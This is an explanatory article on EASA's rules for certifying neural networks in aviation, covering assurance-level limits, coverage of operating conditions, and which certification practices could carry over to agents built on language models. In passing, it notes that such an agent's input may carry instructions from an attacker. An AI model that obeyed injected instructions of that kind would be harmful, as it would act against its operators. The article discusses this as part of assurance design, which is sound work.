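Under EASA's concept paper, no extra safeguard would get a level A neural network accepted, even if the network only advised the pilot. EASA says it set this limit because methods of proof for the most critical uses don't exist yet, and it promises to revisit the limit as experience grows. Level 3 is outside the 2025 proposal for a similar reason, since EASA planned to establish the guidance for Levels 1 and 2 first.

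An inspector can trace each line of ordinary software to a requirement and check that the tests have exercised every part of the program. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that test coverage is meaningless for a neural network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. One test case can give 100 per cent coverage and reveal almost nothing about how the network will handle the next input.

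EASA therefore wants evidence that the tests cover the operational design domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes one method EASA suggests, which is to divide the range of conditions into small boxes and check the data and the model's stability in each. If engineers split each of $d$ conditions into $k$ ranges, the number of boxes is

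$$N = k^d.$$

Dividing three conditions into ten ranges each gives 1,000 combinations, which is manageable. Twelve conditions give a trillion, so a million test recordings would cover at most one combination in a million. Engineers can merge conditions or rule out impossible combinations, but they have to justify each shortcut.

A temporary limit can still last for decades. In October 2024, EASA was aiming to introduce Level 2 around 2035 and expected no autonomous systems in commercial aviation until after 2050. Those dates look cautious after two years of rapid progress in AI, although better models alone don't provide the proof still missing for certification.

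The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers and warned against giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. That position would exclude much of Level 2. The association has a professional interest in keeping pilots in charge, but it also worries about systems that nobody can inspect, and the same concern led EASA to exclude levels A and B.

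By contrast, the draft third issue would allow the required assurance level to be lowered by one step for an AI system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall, according to mefby. This would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would judge each case. A good argument for the change is that a rule that considers only failures could keep out a warning system that prevents more accidents than it causes. But if the C limit stayed in place, lowering a level B function to C could also make it eligible for approval, and EASA would need to state whether it intends that.

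### What agents built on language models could borrow

Agents built on language models fall outside NPA 2025-07, which defers generative AI. Many would be excluded anyway because their developers used reinforcement learning. The draft third issue would allow some ready-made language models, but mefby reports that it covers only AI built for specific jobs in defined contexts. A general office agent with a browser and a command line hardly fits that description.

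EASA's method requires knowing the system's function in advance. The radio assistant outputs a frequency, so an assessor can work out what a wrong one would do. An agent that writes and runs its own code has no such limited set of outputs. Mitchell and colleagues made the same argument against full autonomy. The agent's input can also be any text, including instructions from an attacker, so dividing its operating conditions into boxes would be nearly impossible.

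The rules on data would be nearly as hard to meet. EASA expects applicants to document how they selected and labelled the training data, but a company that rents a language model usually can't see that data. Even for conventional aviation AI, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about operating conditions into evidence about the model.

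Other parts of aviation certification would transfer well to AI agents. Companies could classify an agent's authority and the severity of its failures separately, then refuse uses for which nobody knows how to produce adequate evidence. They could also fix the model version and repeat the tests before changing it. An agent with lasting memory would need similar controls on what it remembers, since its memories can change its behaviour even when the model stays the same.

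These methods work better when the agent's job is narrower. The manufacturer could declare that its invoice agent handles only registered suppliers, known currencies and payments up to $80,000, and test it across those ranges. It could also have the payment system reject everything else. These measures would cover much of the agent's routine work but not the fraud case, in which every value looks normal.

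EASA's conference paper also covers AI tools that airlines, maintenance firms and other approved organisations use on the ground. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without that check, the organisation should have the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk. For example, if a language model drafts an aircraft's inspection schedule, an engineer can verify it independently by recalculating every interval from the maintenance manual, but not by reading the draft and finding it plausible.
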